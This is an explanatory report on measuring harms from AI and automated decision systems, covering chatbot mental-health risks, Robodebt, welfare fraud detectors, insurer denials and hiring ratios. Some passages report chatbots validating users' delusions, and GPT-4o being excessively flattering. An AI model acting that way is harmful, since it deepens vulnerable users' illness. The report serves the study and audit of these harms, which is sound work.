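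1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18% were American. It accounted for about 75% of traffic to the main chatbots at first and 60% later. Scaling up to all chatbots gives about 34 million weekly American users at the start and 243 million at the end.
2. Assuming that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, exposure was about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. It grew by a factor of 3.
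3. OpenAI's test results suggested how often ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response. The researchers assumed 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, and 8% from October, after an update to GPT-5. They applied these percentages to every chatbot.
4. That gives about 2.4 million conversations with undesired responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harm grew by a factor of 4 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 1.67.
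5. The harm rate was therefore 2.4 ÷ 4 = 60% in 2024 and 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 33% in 2025. The ratio of the growth factors, 1.67 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.56, gives the same fall of about 44%. (The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7.)

Exposure rose and the harm rate fell, so the trajectory is "mitigating", even though the number of undesired responses rose by about 1.6 million.

The yearly totals don't show a reversal during 2025. On the same assumptions, the number of conversations that included an undesired response fell from about 65,000 a week in January to about 29,000 in December, even though the number of relevant conversations more than tripled. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

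### How firm the verdict is

To estimate the probability of each verdict, the researchers guessed that each harm estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then ran simulations with values drawn mostly from those ranges. The resulting probabilities were 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

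With these inputs, the harm rate falls in about 82% of simulations, rises in about 14% and barely changes in the rest. The method subtracts the 14% from the 82% and treats the difference, 68%, as its confidence in the direction of change. It divides the 68% between "mitigating" and "escalating" in proportion to their shares of the simulations, and labels the remaining 32% or so "unclassifiable". The 58.6% is the "mitigating" share of the 68%, though it is easy to mistake for the probability that the harm rate fell.

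The simulations also treat errors in harm and exposure as independent, even though the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired responses. If they overestimated the number of users by the same proportion throughout, both totals would be too high but the harm rate would not change. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shares of 60%, 20% and 8%.

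Those shares are probably too high for ordinary use. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also counted as an error any response that did not fully comply with its guidelines, which could include failings much milder than encouraging self-harm. If all three shares were ten times too high, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 instead of 2.4 million and 4 million, but the harm rate would still have fallen by 44%.

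The verdict could change if ChatGPT improved less than assumed. The assumed drop from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found only 52% fewer undesired answers. A 52% reduction would lower the share from 60% to about 29%. Even if ChatGPT had improved that much as early as August, the harm rate for 2025 would be about 43%. With the same uncertainty factors, the method would then assign about 55% to "unclassifiable" and 33% to "mitigating".

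Other chatbots may not have improved as much as ChatGPT. If ChatGPT accounted for 60% of use from August and other chatbots still gave undesired responses 60% of the time, the overall rate for 2025 would be about 44%. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, and many teenagers use chatbots that play characters. The largest such service, Character.AI, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Conversations there could have become more dangerous while the average for all chatbots improved, so teenagers and character chatbots need their own estimates.

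The rise in exposure is more certain. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure in October 2025, and the researchers applied it to the whole of both years. Exposure could have fallen only if the true share in 2024 was above 0.45%. OpenAI also estimated that non-compliant responses to conversations about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% as it introduced its new safeguards. It seems likely that ChatGPT's responses became safer during 2025, but the evidence doesn't establish by how much. Clinical evidence would be needed to establish how many people were injured by a response.

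### Who must report incidents

The databases would miss less harm if companies had to report it themselves. A few laws now require such reports, but mostly from developers, which the EU AI Act calls providers.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | Formally applies, but the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
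| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office | In force since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The state government | Starts in January 2027 |

Article 73 began to apply on 2 August 2026 with most of the AI Act, because the EU's July 2026 amending regulation, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, does not list it among the postponed provisions. But it will have little practical effect until the postponed rules that determine which systems are high-risk begin to apply, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment also postponed deployers' duty to tell providers and authorities about serious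 incidents they discover.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A welfare agency that installed its fraud detector in 2025 and never modified it could therefore remain outside the reporting rules until then.

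The amendment also changed who receives some reports. Providers will report to the AI Office if they built both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model behind it, with some exceptions, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission had not yet published its final guidance on Article 73 when Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* described the changes in 2026.

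Many harms fall outside the EU rules, even when the rules are fully in force. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* summarises the draft guidance as covering death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. In financial services, the Act requires a separate report only for incidents involving fundamental rights, according to A&O Shearman. A discriminatory loan refusal would need such a report, but an ordinary error that cost a customer money would not.

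The American laws are narrower. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they apply to a handful of frontier developers and cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. SB 53 would not cover a hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of Californians. Neither law requires the reports to be made public, and the EU does not have to combine or publish those its various authorities receive. Outside auditors may therefore gain little from any of these laws.

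### What compulsory crash reports add

The United States has a more mature reporting system for self-driving cars. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. These include crashes in which an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing or someone goes to hospital. Companies must report them even if no journalist heard about them.

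Mengesha and colleagues found 537 of these reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, an increase of 90%. But they estimate that self-driving cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 reports per million miles. They gave "mitigating" a probability of 91%, much higher than in the chatbot case, mainly because the crash reports needed far less guesswork than the estimates of undesired responses.

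Two companies may report the same crash, and early reports can be incomplete. The mileage is weaker evidence than the reports, because the researchers estimated it from an industry association's figures and Waymo's public announcements. To scale Waymo's mileage up to the whole industry, they averaged its share of the industry's miles, about 49%, and its share of the crash reports, 68%. Using 68% alone would give about 7.5 reports per million miles in 2025, and using 49% would give about 4.4. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion holds with either share.

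Compulsory reports also depend on what companies choose to notice. Turri and Dzombak (2022) suggest letting people report AI incidents anonymously, and cite the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. A caseworker whose colleagues approve every flag without opening the file could then report this practice without risking her job.

A welfare agency could produce a harm rate more easily than a car company, because it already knows how many claimants its detector scored. If it published that number each year with the number of benefit stoppages later found to be wrong, outsiders could calculate a minimum harm rate without relying on news reports.

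## Measuring financial loss and wrongful denial

Auditors should start by checking the flagged cases, because a fraud detector can classify nearly every claimant correctly and still be wrong about most of those it flags. A minimum estimate of how often payments were wrongly stopped doesn't show how much money each claimant lost or how many mistakes went uncorrected.

### False accusations

Suppose a detector scores 100,000 claimants, of whom 1% are committing fraud. It catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants.

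1. Of the 1,000 fraudsters, it flags 800.
2. Of the 99,000 honest claimants, it flags 4,950.
3. It therefore flags 5,750 people, of whom 4,950 ÷ 5,750 = 86% are innocent.

The agency could truthfully say that the detector judges about 95% of claimants correctly. But a detector that never flagged anyone would score 99%. A flagged claimant has more use for the share of flags that are false:

false share = (1 − p) × f ÷ [(1 − p) × f + p × c]

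Here p is the share of claimants committing fraud, f is the share of honest claimants flagged, and c is the share of fraudsters caught. With the same detector, the false share falls quickly as fraud becomes more common:

| Fraud rate | Fraudsters flagged | Honest claimants flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 86% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 4,750 | 54% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 36% |

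Agencies rarely know their true fraud rate. An agency that counted every flagged claimant as a fraudster would estimate the rate at 5.75%, nearly six times the true figure, and would greatly overestimate its detector's reliability. Investigating a random sample of claimants gives a better estimate.

The harm also depends on what happens after the detector flags someone. If payments stop automatically, 4,950 innocent people lose money. If caseworkers investigate first and clear 90% of the innocent, 495 innocent people still lose money, and they make up 38% of those who lose payments. The 4,455 whom the caseworkers cleared may have waited weeks for their money. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials went further and demanded that parents repay whole years of benefits over suspicions or small errors.

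### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised false debts through simple automation, without prediction or machine learning, but auditors would measure its harm in the same way. Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement with its victims, describes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* how the scheme worked from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported while on benefits. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who didn't supply enough information received a debt, which the government could collect by cutting later benefits, taking tax refunds or drawing on bank accounts.

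In a hypothetical case, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefits for the other half, when she earns nothing. The benefit rates are invented to keep the sums simple.

1. She earns 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000 over the year.
2. The system divides this by 26 fortnights and assumes she earned A$1,000 in each.
3. During her 13 fortnights on benefits she correctly reported no income, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000.
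4. The full benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. On an income of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to 600 − 0.5 × 800 = A$200, so the system concludes that the agency overpaid her by A$400 a fortnight.
5. It raises a debt of 13 × A$400 = A$5,200, although she owes nothing.

Her annual income was correct, so an auditor who checked only the tax data would have found no mistake. The error was to assume that she earned it evenly. Averaging is accurate for someone paid the same amount every fortnight, but it can be badly wrong for casual and seasonal workers.

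According to Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, or roughly A$1,970 each. The government has since admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied only on averaging. It had received legal advice to that effect, and numerous tribunal decisions had rejected the method, but it kept using averaging on people other than the claimants who won.

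A class action led to a first settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been reckless about it. The government agreed to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million on top of the first, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. The second settlement includes A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for legal costs. Debts the government had already refunded or cancelled are separate.

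SBS reported that about 125,000 people registered for the new settlement. That is at most 29% of the 433,000. Claimants did not have to register for the 2021 settlement, and one objector to the new terms argued that many vulnerable people would not realise they now had to.

Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while payments for individually assessed claims will start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*, updated October 2026). The company that helped fund the case is to receive A$35 million from the compensation but has gone to the appeals court over its payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September, AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported plans for a law to exempt the payments from tax and income tests. Without an exemption, people still on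 low incomes might have lost some of the money under the benefit rules.

### The parts of a financial loss

Some people with a Robodebt did owe the government something. Officials recalculated some debts from actual income, and the settlement treats people differently according to the result. The amounts recovered and owed in this table are invented, but the fixed payments are real:

| Situation | Recovered | Lawfully owed | Wrongly taken | Fixed payment |
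|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole debt came from averaging | A$3,000 | A$0 | A$3,000 | A$1,750 |
| The recalculated debt was less than the sum recovered | A$3,000 | A$1,200 | A$1,800 | A$1,750 |
| The recalculated debt was at least the sum recovered | A$1,000 | A$1,200 | A$0 | A$1,000, with evidence of loss |
| The government recovered nothing | A$0 | A$0 | A$0 | A$1,000, with evidence of loss |

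The third column depends on the baseline. If auditors compare what happened with a lawful calculation, the person in the third row lost no money directly. If they compare it with her receiving no demand until the government had a lawful basis for one, the government wrongly took A$1,000 from her, at least for a time. Auditors can report both figures, as long as they don't add them together.

Money wrongly taken is only the first part of the loss. A person who has to find A$5,200 may borrow at high interest or fall behind on her rent, which is consequential loss. She may also spend days looking for old payslips. For a debt that the government later refunds, the remaining loss is:

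loss after refund = money taken − refund + consequential loss + value of time spent

Suppose the woman in the earlier example pays the A$5,200 and gets it back two years later. She put A$3,000 on a credit card at 20% simple interest, which cost her A$1,200. The other A$2,200 came from savings that would have earned 4% a year, or A$176 over the two years. She also paid A$150 in late fees on her rent and spent 25 hours on the dispute, worth A$625 at A$25 an hour. After a full refund, she is still worse off by A$2,151, or 41% of the original debt. Adding lost savings interest on the A$3,000 would be double counting, because she never took that money out of savings.

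The value of time is the most debatable part of this calculation. If auditors use each person's own wage, an hour of an unemployed person's time counts for little or nothing. Using one rate for everyone avoids this, and auditors should also publish the number of hours so that readers can apply a different rate. Even ten hours for each of 433,000 people would total 4.33 million hours, worth about A$108 million at A$25 an hour, and this loss would not appear in a department's accounts.

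Distress needs a separate figure from financial loss, because a small debt can terrify one person and only annoy another. Under the Robodebt settlement, people can accept a fixed payment or ask for an individual assessment. The assessment covers further economic loss, up to A$20,000 for non-economic loss that follows from economic loss or physical harm, and up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. People can also claim uncapped aggravated damages and interest. The scheme has no separate heading for time. It also covers close companions who developed a psychiatric illness because of a death that a Robodebt contributed to. Beach says there are many documented deaths connected to the debts.

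The settlement pays nothing to people who received a letter about their income, supplied their records, and so never had a debt based on averaging. Beach considered this a fair way to divide limited money. An audit should still count the hours these people spent answering the letter and any distress it caused.

Compensation under the two settlements totals about A$587 million, or 78% of the A$751 million recovered. Settlements reflect bargaining and legal risk, so this figure does not measure what people lost, but it suggests that an audit of only the money taken would have missed much of the harm.

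### Comparing how often groups are refused

The harm from being denied a job interview or medical treatment is harder to price. Auditors often begin by comparing how often different groups receive favourable decisions. The impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the highest group's rate. American regulators adopted the four-fifths rule for hiring in 1978, and under it they generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. New York City's hiring audit law also uses impact ratios.

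Suppose hiring software invites 200 of 1,000 men (20%) and 90 of 600 women (15%) to interview. The women's impact ratio is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Inviting six more women would raise their rate to 16% and the ratio to exactly 0.8. An employer can therefore satisfy the rule by inviting 96 women, 24 fewer than the 120 it would invite at the men's rate.

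The impact ratio also depends on which decision the auditors count. If a welfare agency approves 98% of claims from one group and 94% from another, the ratio is 0.96, which is close to parity. But the agency refuses 2% of the first group's claims and 6% of the second's, a rate three times as high. For benefits that most applicants receive, auditors should compare refusals as well as approvals.

The ratio also doesn't account for the number of applicants. A failing ratio of 0.75 could mean that an employer invited three of 20 women and four of 20 men, a difference of one person. A ratio of 0.85 passes, but if a larger employer invites 17% of 50,000 women and 20% of men, the women receive 1,500 fewer invitations than they would at the men's rate.

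Equal rates for broad groups can hide unequal treatment of smaller ones. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the software invites 30 younger men, 20 older men, 20 younger women and 30 older women. Men and women then have the same rate, as do younger and older people, so both comparisons give a ratio of 1. But the rate for older men and younger women is 0.67 times the rate for the other two groups (20 ÷ 30).

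The ratio's main limitation is that it doesn't show whether anyone deserved a different decision. Like a paired test, it can't detect wrongful refusals that fall equally on every group, and a low ratio may reflect a real difference in eligibility. Auditors can review a sample of decisions and compare how often eligible people in each group were refused.

### What successful appeals can show

Appeals may help auditors find wrongful refusals with less work, because someone has already decided those cases again. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 people, 200 appeal, and 180 of them win. The overturn rate is 90%, but it covers only the 200 people who appealed, so it doesn't show that 90% of all refusals were wrong.

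1. If every appeal reached the right result, at least 180 refusals were wrong, or 1.8% of the total.
2. Nobody has reviewed the other 9,800. If all of them were wrong too, the total would be 180 + 9,800 = 9,980, or 99.8%.
3. The true share could be anywhere between 1.8% and 99.8%.

People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the overturn rate would overstate the share of all refusals that were wrong. But sick or frightened people may give up even when their cases are strong. We can't tell from the appeals which effect is larger.

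Auditors can estimate how many refusals were wrong by reviewing a random sample of those that nobody appealed. Suppose a system issues 10,000 refusals, and 180 of the 200 appeals succeed. Assuming the appeals were decided correctly, they show only that between 1.8% and 99.8% of all refusals were wrong. If reviewers then sample 400 of the 9,800 unappealed refusals and find that 60 were wrong, or 15%, this implies about 1,470 wrongful refusals among the 9,800. Adding the 180 successful appeals gives 1,650, or 16.5% of all refusals. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true figure is probably between 13% and 20%.

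A refusal that is reversed on appeal was not necessarily a mistake. The applicant may have sent a missing document only with the appeal, or an insurer may have decided that paying was cheaper than arguing. Upheld refusals can also be wrong, particularly when the organisation that made the decision hears the appeal. Auditors should therefore review some decided appeals as well as the refusals that nobody challenged.

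### The lawsuits over Medicare Advantage

This uncertainty affects a widely repeated claim about American health insurance. Under Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers to cover people who are mostly over 65. UnitedHealth, one of these insurers, owns naviHealth, whose software nH Predict estimates how long a patient should need care after leaving hospital.

In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) describes the case of Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

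The lawsuit is also the source of the claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". According to Potter, the complaint alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals against these denials, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% may be an accurate overturn rate, but it can't be used to infer an error rate. If 0.2% of denials led to an appeal, the share of denials that were wrongful could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

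In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing, the plaintiffs allege that the software was the main factor in deciding how much care patients got and that staff had to follow it. UnitedHealth replies that physicians, not AI, made the decisions.

In February 2025 the court dismissed five of the seven legal claims. The remaining two concern whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. A ruling on that question is a poor substitute for an audit, because a refusal can be right or wrong whether a physician or software made it. A verdict for either side would not establish how many patients needed the care that UnitedHealth refused.

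The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. Its *Order* (2026), issued in March, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the software works, why the company developed it, and how an internal board oversaw it. It did not require the company to disclose the source code or data.

The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This comparison makes it more plausible that the software played a larger role, but it doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong or rule out other changes at the company as the cause.

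The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a defence and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The new defence concerns how to measure the loss. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs propose two alternative measures: the amount members overpaid for insurance worth less than promised, or the damage caused by breaking the coverage terms. UnitedHealth answers the first with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over a price filed with a regulator.

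These two measures can give very different results. Suppose a million members each overpaid by $2 a month, while 1,000 patients wrongly lost care worth $15,000 each. The first measure gives $24 million a year and the second $15 million. But the first counts the same $24 loss for a family that paid for months of nursing care as for a healthy member who never made a claim. The second is much closer to what people suffered, provided it includes those who went without care because they couldn't pay.

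Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar case in Kentucky. The *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used nH Predict to override the patients' own doctors. Humana argues in the *Rule 26F Report* (2025) that only a person-by-person study of medical records and the software's outputs could show who, if anyone, was injured. That is a reasonable point about whom to compensate, but a random sample could estimate how many people were injured. The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to seek permission to sue on behalf of all affected members. Arguments on that request can run until April 2027.

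### What the insurers' own figures add

Official data are better evidence than the 90% claim, although they don't isolate the effect of software. Insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve treatment before they pay for it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

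In June 2026, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report on admissions to skilled nursing facilities. PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians who work in long-term care, summarises the report's figures for 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12% of requests, patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials.

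| Source of the figures | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Lowest possible wrongful share | Highest possible wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegation against UnitedHealth | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |

The ranges are correct only if every appeal reached the right result. If so, at least a sixth of the nursing-facility denials were wrong, a far stronger finding than the lawsuit's figures support. The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially refused some people medically necessary care, and the AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* quotes the inspector general's concern about denials that nobody appealed.

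The American Hospital Association (AHA) summarises the report's separate figures for naviHealth. The company handled half of all admission requests and denied 14% of those it handled, compared with 11% for insurers that decided requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients or providers appealed. These figures are consistent with the plaintiffs' complaint but don't prove it. naviHealth's patients may have differed from the others, and the figures cover admission requests, whereas Lokken's dispute was about how long his care should last.

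Overturn rates are a poor way to rank insurers. For inpatient rehabilitation, AHA reports rates from 14% to 86%. The insurer with 14% may have made better initial decisions, or it may have been less willing to admit mistakes. Changes over time are also hard to interpret. According to KFF, the share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. If more of the newer appeals were weak, the overturn rate could fall without any improvement in insurers' decisions.

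New rules require more insurers to publish denial and appeal figures. *Where prior authorization stands*, from Becker's, reports KFF's finding that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of prior authorization requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that were appealed. Different reporting rules may explain part of the change from 2024. The published totals also don't show which services insurers refused, so a rise in denials of nursing care could be hidden by the figures for routine scans.

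An earlier review by the inspector general came closest to what a harm audit needs because its sample included denials that nobody had appealed, so it could estimate the share of all denials that were wrongful. Experts examined a random sample of 250 denied authorizations and 250 denied payments from 15 of the largest insurers. The American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022) reports that 13% of the authorization denials and 18% of the payment denials were errors. The insurers had applied clinical criteria that were not in Medicare's rules, asked for unnecessary documents, and made mistakes in both manual and computerised reviews.

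The 13% wrongful denial rate comes from 250 cases, so it could be off by about four percentage points either way. The sample is also several years old, and the rate may well have changed by 2024. If it had not, about 530,000 of that year's 4.1 million denials were wrong, and successful appeals corrected at most about 380,000 of them. Repeating the review and recording whether software had recommended each denial would be more informative to the public than another year of overturn rates.

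### When the system predicts the wrong thing

An accurate system can also deny people help because it has the wrong objective. In 2019, a study in *Science* examined an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. As *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) recounts, the algorithm predicted future health-care costs and treated them as a measure of need. Because health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

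With a closer measure of need, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those selected for extra help, instead of 17.7%. A test of how well the algorithm predicted costs would have missed this shortfall. An impact ratio would also have missed it, because Black patients were about 12% of the people studied and the algorithm selected them at a higher rate than white patients. The researchers found the shortfall by comparing the algorithm's scores with how ill people were.

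The researchers took the result to the developer, which confirmed it on its own data. Together they tested a version that predicted illness as well as cost, and it removed 84% of the disparity. The figures describe an algorithm from 2019, so they don't show how large such gaps are in hospitals today.

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that many audits still start too late, after an institution has chosen what the system should predict. An audit can then give official approval to an unfair policy, which they call "bias laundering". They want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who gains and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. The question of who gains and who bears the errors covers burdens that an agency moves onto other people. A system that saves a department an hour of investigation but gives each claimant ten hours of paperwork may look efficient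 only because nobody counted the claimants' time.

Australia's Robodebt scheme illustrates why an audit should question a system's objective and what its measurements represent. The government expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. An audit that accepted this objective would have counted every dollar recovered as a success, and equal error rates across groups would not have made the debts lawful. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services had warned that the law based entitlements on people's actual fortnightly income. Anyone who asked what the averaged income figure was supposed to represent could have found the flaw.

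Auditors can test whether a system serves its stated purpose without deciding whether that purpose is a good one, so they don't need a mandate to make policy. For the health algorithm, this means checking whether patients with the same score are equally ill. For Robodebt, it would have meant comparing averaged income with a few hundred people's payslips. Whether a government should pursue old benefit debts at all is a political question. If auditors present their answer to it as a measurement, the agency can more easily dismiss their other findings.

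## Measuring psychological injury

Auditors must infer psychological injury from conversations, questionnaires, medical notes and what relatives remember. They have no record of it comparable to the bank statements they can use to work out the cost of a false debt.

### Risky replies, distressed users and injuries

Discussions of chatbots and mental health often conflate risky outputs, distressed users and injuries. A risky output is a reply that could hurt someone, such as one that agrees with a user who believes her neighbours are spying on her. A distressed user shows signs of a crisis while using the system, whatever the cause. OpenAI's weekly estimates of users with signs of psychosis or suicidal planning count these people. An injury is a worsening of someone's mental health caused by the system.

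Any of these can occur alone. The woman may ignore the reply, and a suicidal man may be safer because he talked to a chatbot that referred him to a crisis line. An injury can also develop even when the chatbot writes nothing plainly unsafe. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* gives compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as examples.

| Instrument | What it measures | What remains unknown |
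|---|---|---|
| Scripted test scored by clinicians, or by a model checked against them | How a chatbot replies to an invented user | Whether a real person would be hurt |
| Symptom questionnaire | How a person feels, as a score | Why the score changed |
| Clinical diagnosis | Whether a person has a disorder | Whether the chatbot contributed |
| Events such as hospital admission, job loss or death | How serious the consequences were | What else could have caused them |

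Questionnaires are easy to repeat, so they are good for tracking change, but they can miss delusions, which are fixed beliefs that contrary evidence doesn't change. A man who wrongly believes that he and his chatbot have made a major discovery in physics may feel very happy, so his score on a well-being scale could improve as he becomes ill. Diagnosing his delusion takes a clinician who can question him.

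### Clinical audits of what chatbots write

In August 2026 Weilnhammer and colleagues published SIM-VAIL, a framework for auditing chatbots in mental health conversations, in *Nature Medicine*. A computer plays a vulnerable user, talks to a chatbot and scores each exchange. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes the design. The researchers created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six intentions, such as getting the chatbot to endorse a risky action. They ran 810 conversations with nine chatbots, an average of three per profile with each chatbot. Conversations lasted up to ten turns, and the scoring covered 13 kinds of risk.

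The University of Oxford, where some of the team work, reports that concerning behaviour was widespread, though less so in newer models. It was most common with simulated psychosis and mania. Risk often grew gradually, as replies that seemed supportive reinforced the user's problem. Replacing a single concerning reply early in a conversation made the later exchanges safer. The automated scores agreed substantially with clinicians' scores for the same conversations.

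Simulated users let auditors test situations that would be unethical to create for a patient. But the researchers designed these users to provoke failures, so the results can't show how often failures occur in ordinary use. Like other scripted tests, these simulations can identify hazards but can't show whether anyone has been injured.

The wording of a test can hide the fact that it measures a model's outputs and not injury to people. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used 18 reported cases of severe harm to generate 2,160 scenarios, which they ran on four models. They classified 37% of the scored replies as "worsens". However, they had scripted the simulated users to deteriorate through the stages of an illness, whatever the model replied. Another language model judged whether each reply made further harm more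 likely, without seeing the earlier conversation. The 37% is therefore the share of scored replies judged to increase risk to a simulated user.

### What 185 accounts of harm contain

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) studies people who may have been injured. It analyses reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. The group removed identifying details before giving the reports to researchers at King's College London. The group's chief executive is a co-author, but the King's researchers coded and analysed the reports independently.

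Discarding duplicates and reports with too little detail left 95 accounts from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Two raters with clinical experience read each account and marked features as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third rater settled disagreements.

The raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55.1%). Of those 102, 50 (49%) described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Across all the accounts, 39 people had gone into hospital, 31 had lost a job and four had died by suicide.

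First-hand and second-hand accounts differed sharply on some points and hardly at all on others:

| Feature marked as present | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |

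People in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it, and relatives may report only the most severe cases. The form for relatives also asked directly whether the person had become isolated, which probably helps explain the 84.4%. Most relatives will not have read the conversations, so they could say little about what the chatbot had encouraged. The two groups also described different people, so the table can't show whose accounts are more accurate. Researchers would need both a first-hand and a second-hand account of the same person to determine that.

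Morrin and colleagues report a previous psychiatric diagnosis in 32.4% of all cases, but the form for relatives didn't ask about diagnoses. Among people describing their own experience, the share was 54.7%. The higher figure is the better one for assessing prior illness, which is the main rival explanation for these cases.

The study cannot show how common injury is, because the people in it selected themselves and nobody knows how many others used chatbots just as heavily without trouble. It also cannot establish cause, because it has no comparison group and nobody verified the accounts. Loneliness might both lead someone to a chatbot and make them ill, or the early stages of an illness might keep someone up all night talking to one. Reported harms clustered in mid-2025, shortly after OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but Morrin and colleagues note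 that growing use could also explain the cluster. They call their findings preliminary signal detection, a term from drug safety for spotting a possible problem that needs proper investigation.

### How far the raters agreed

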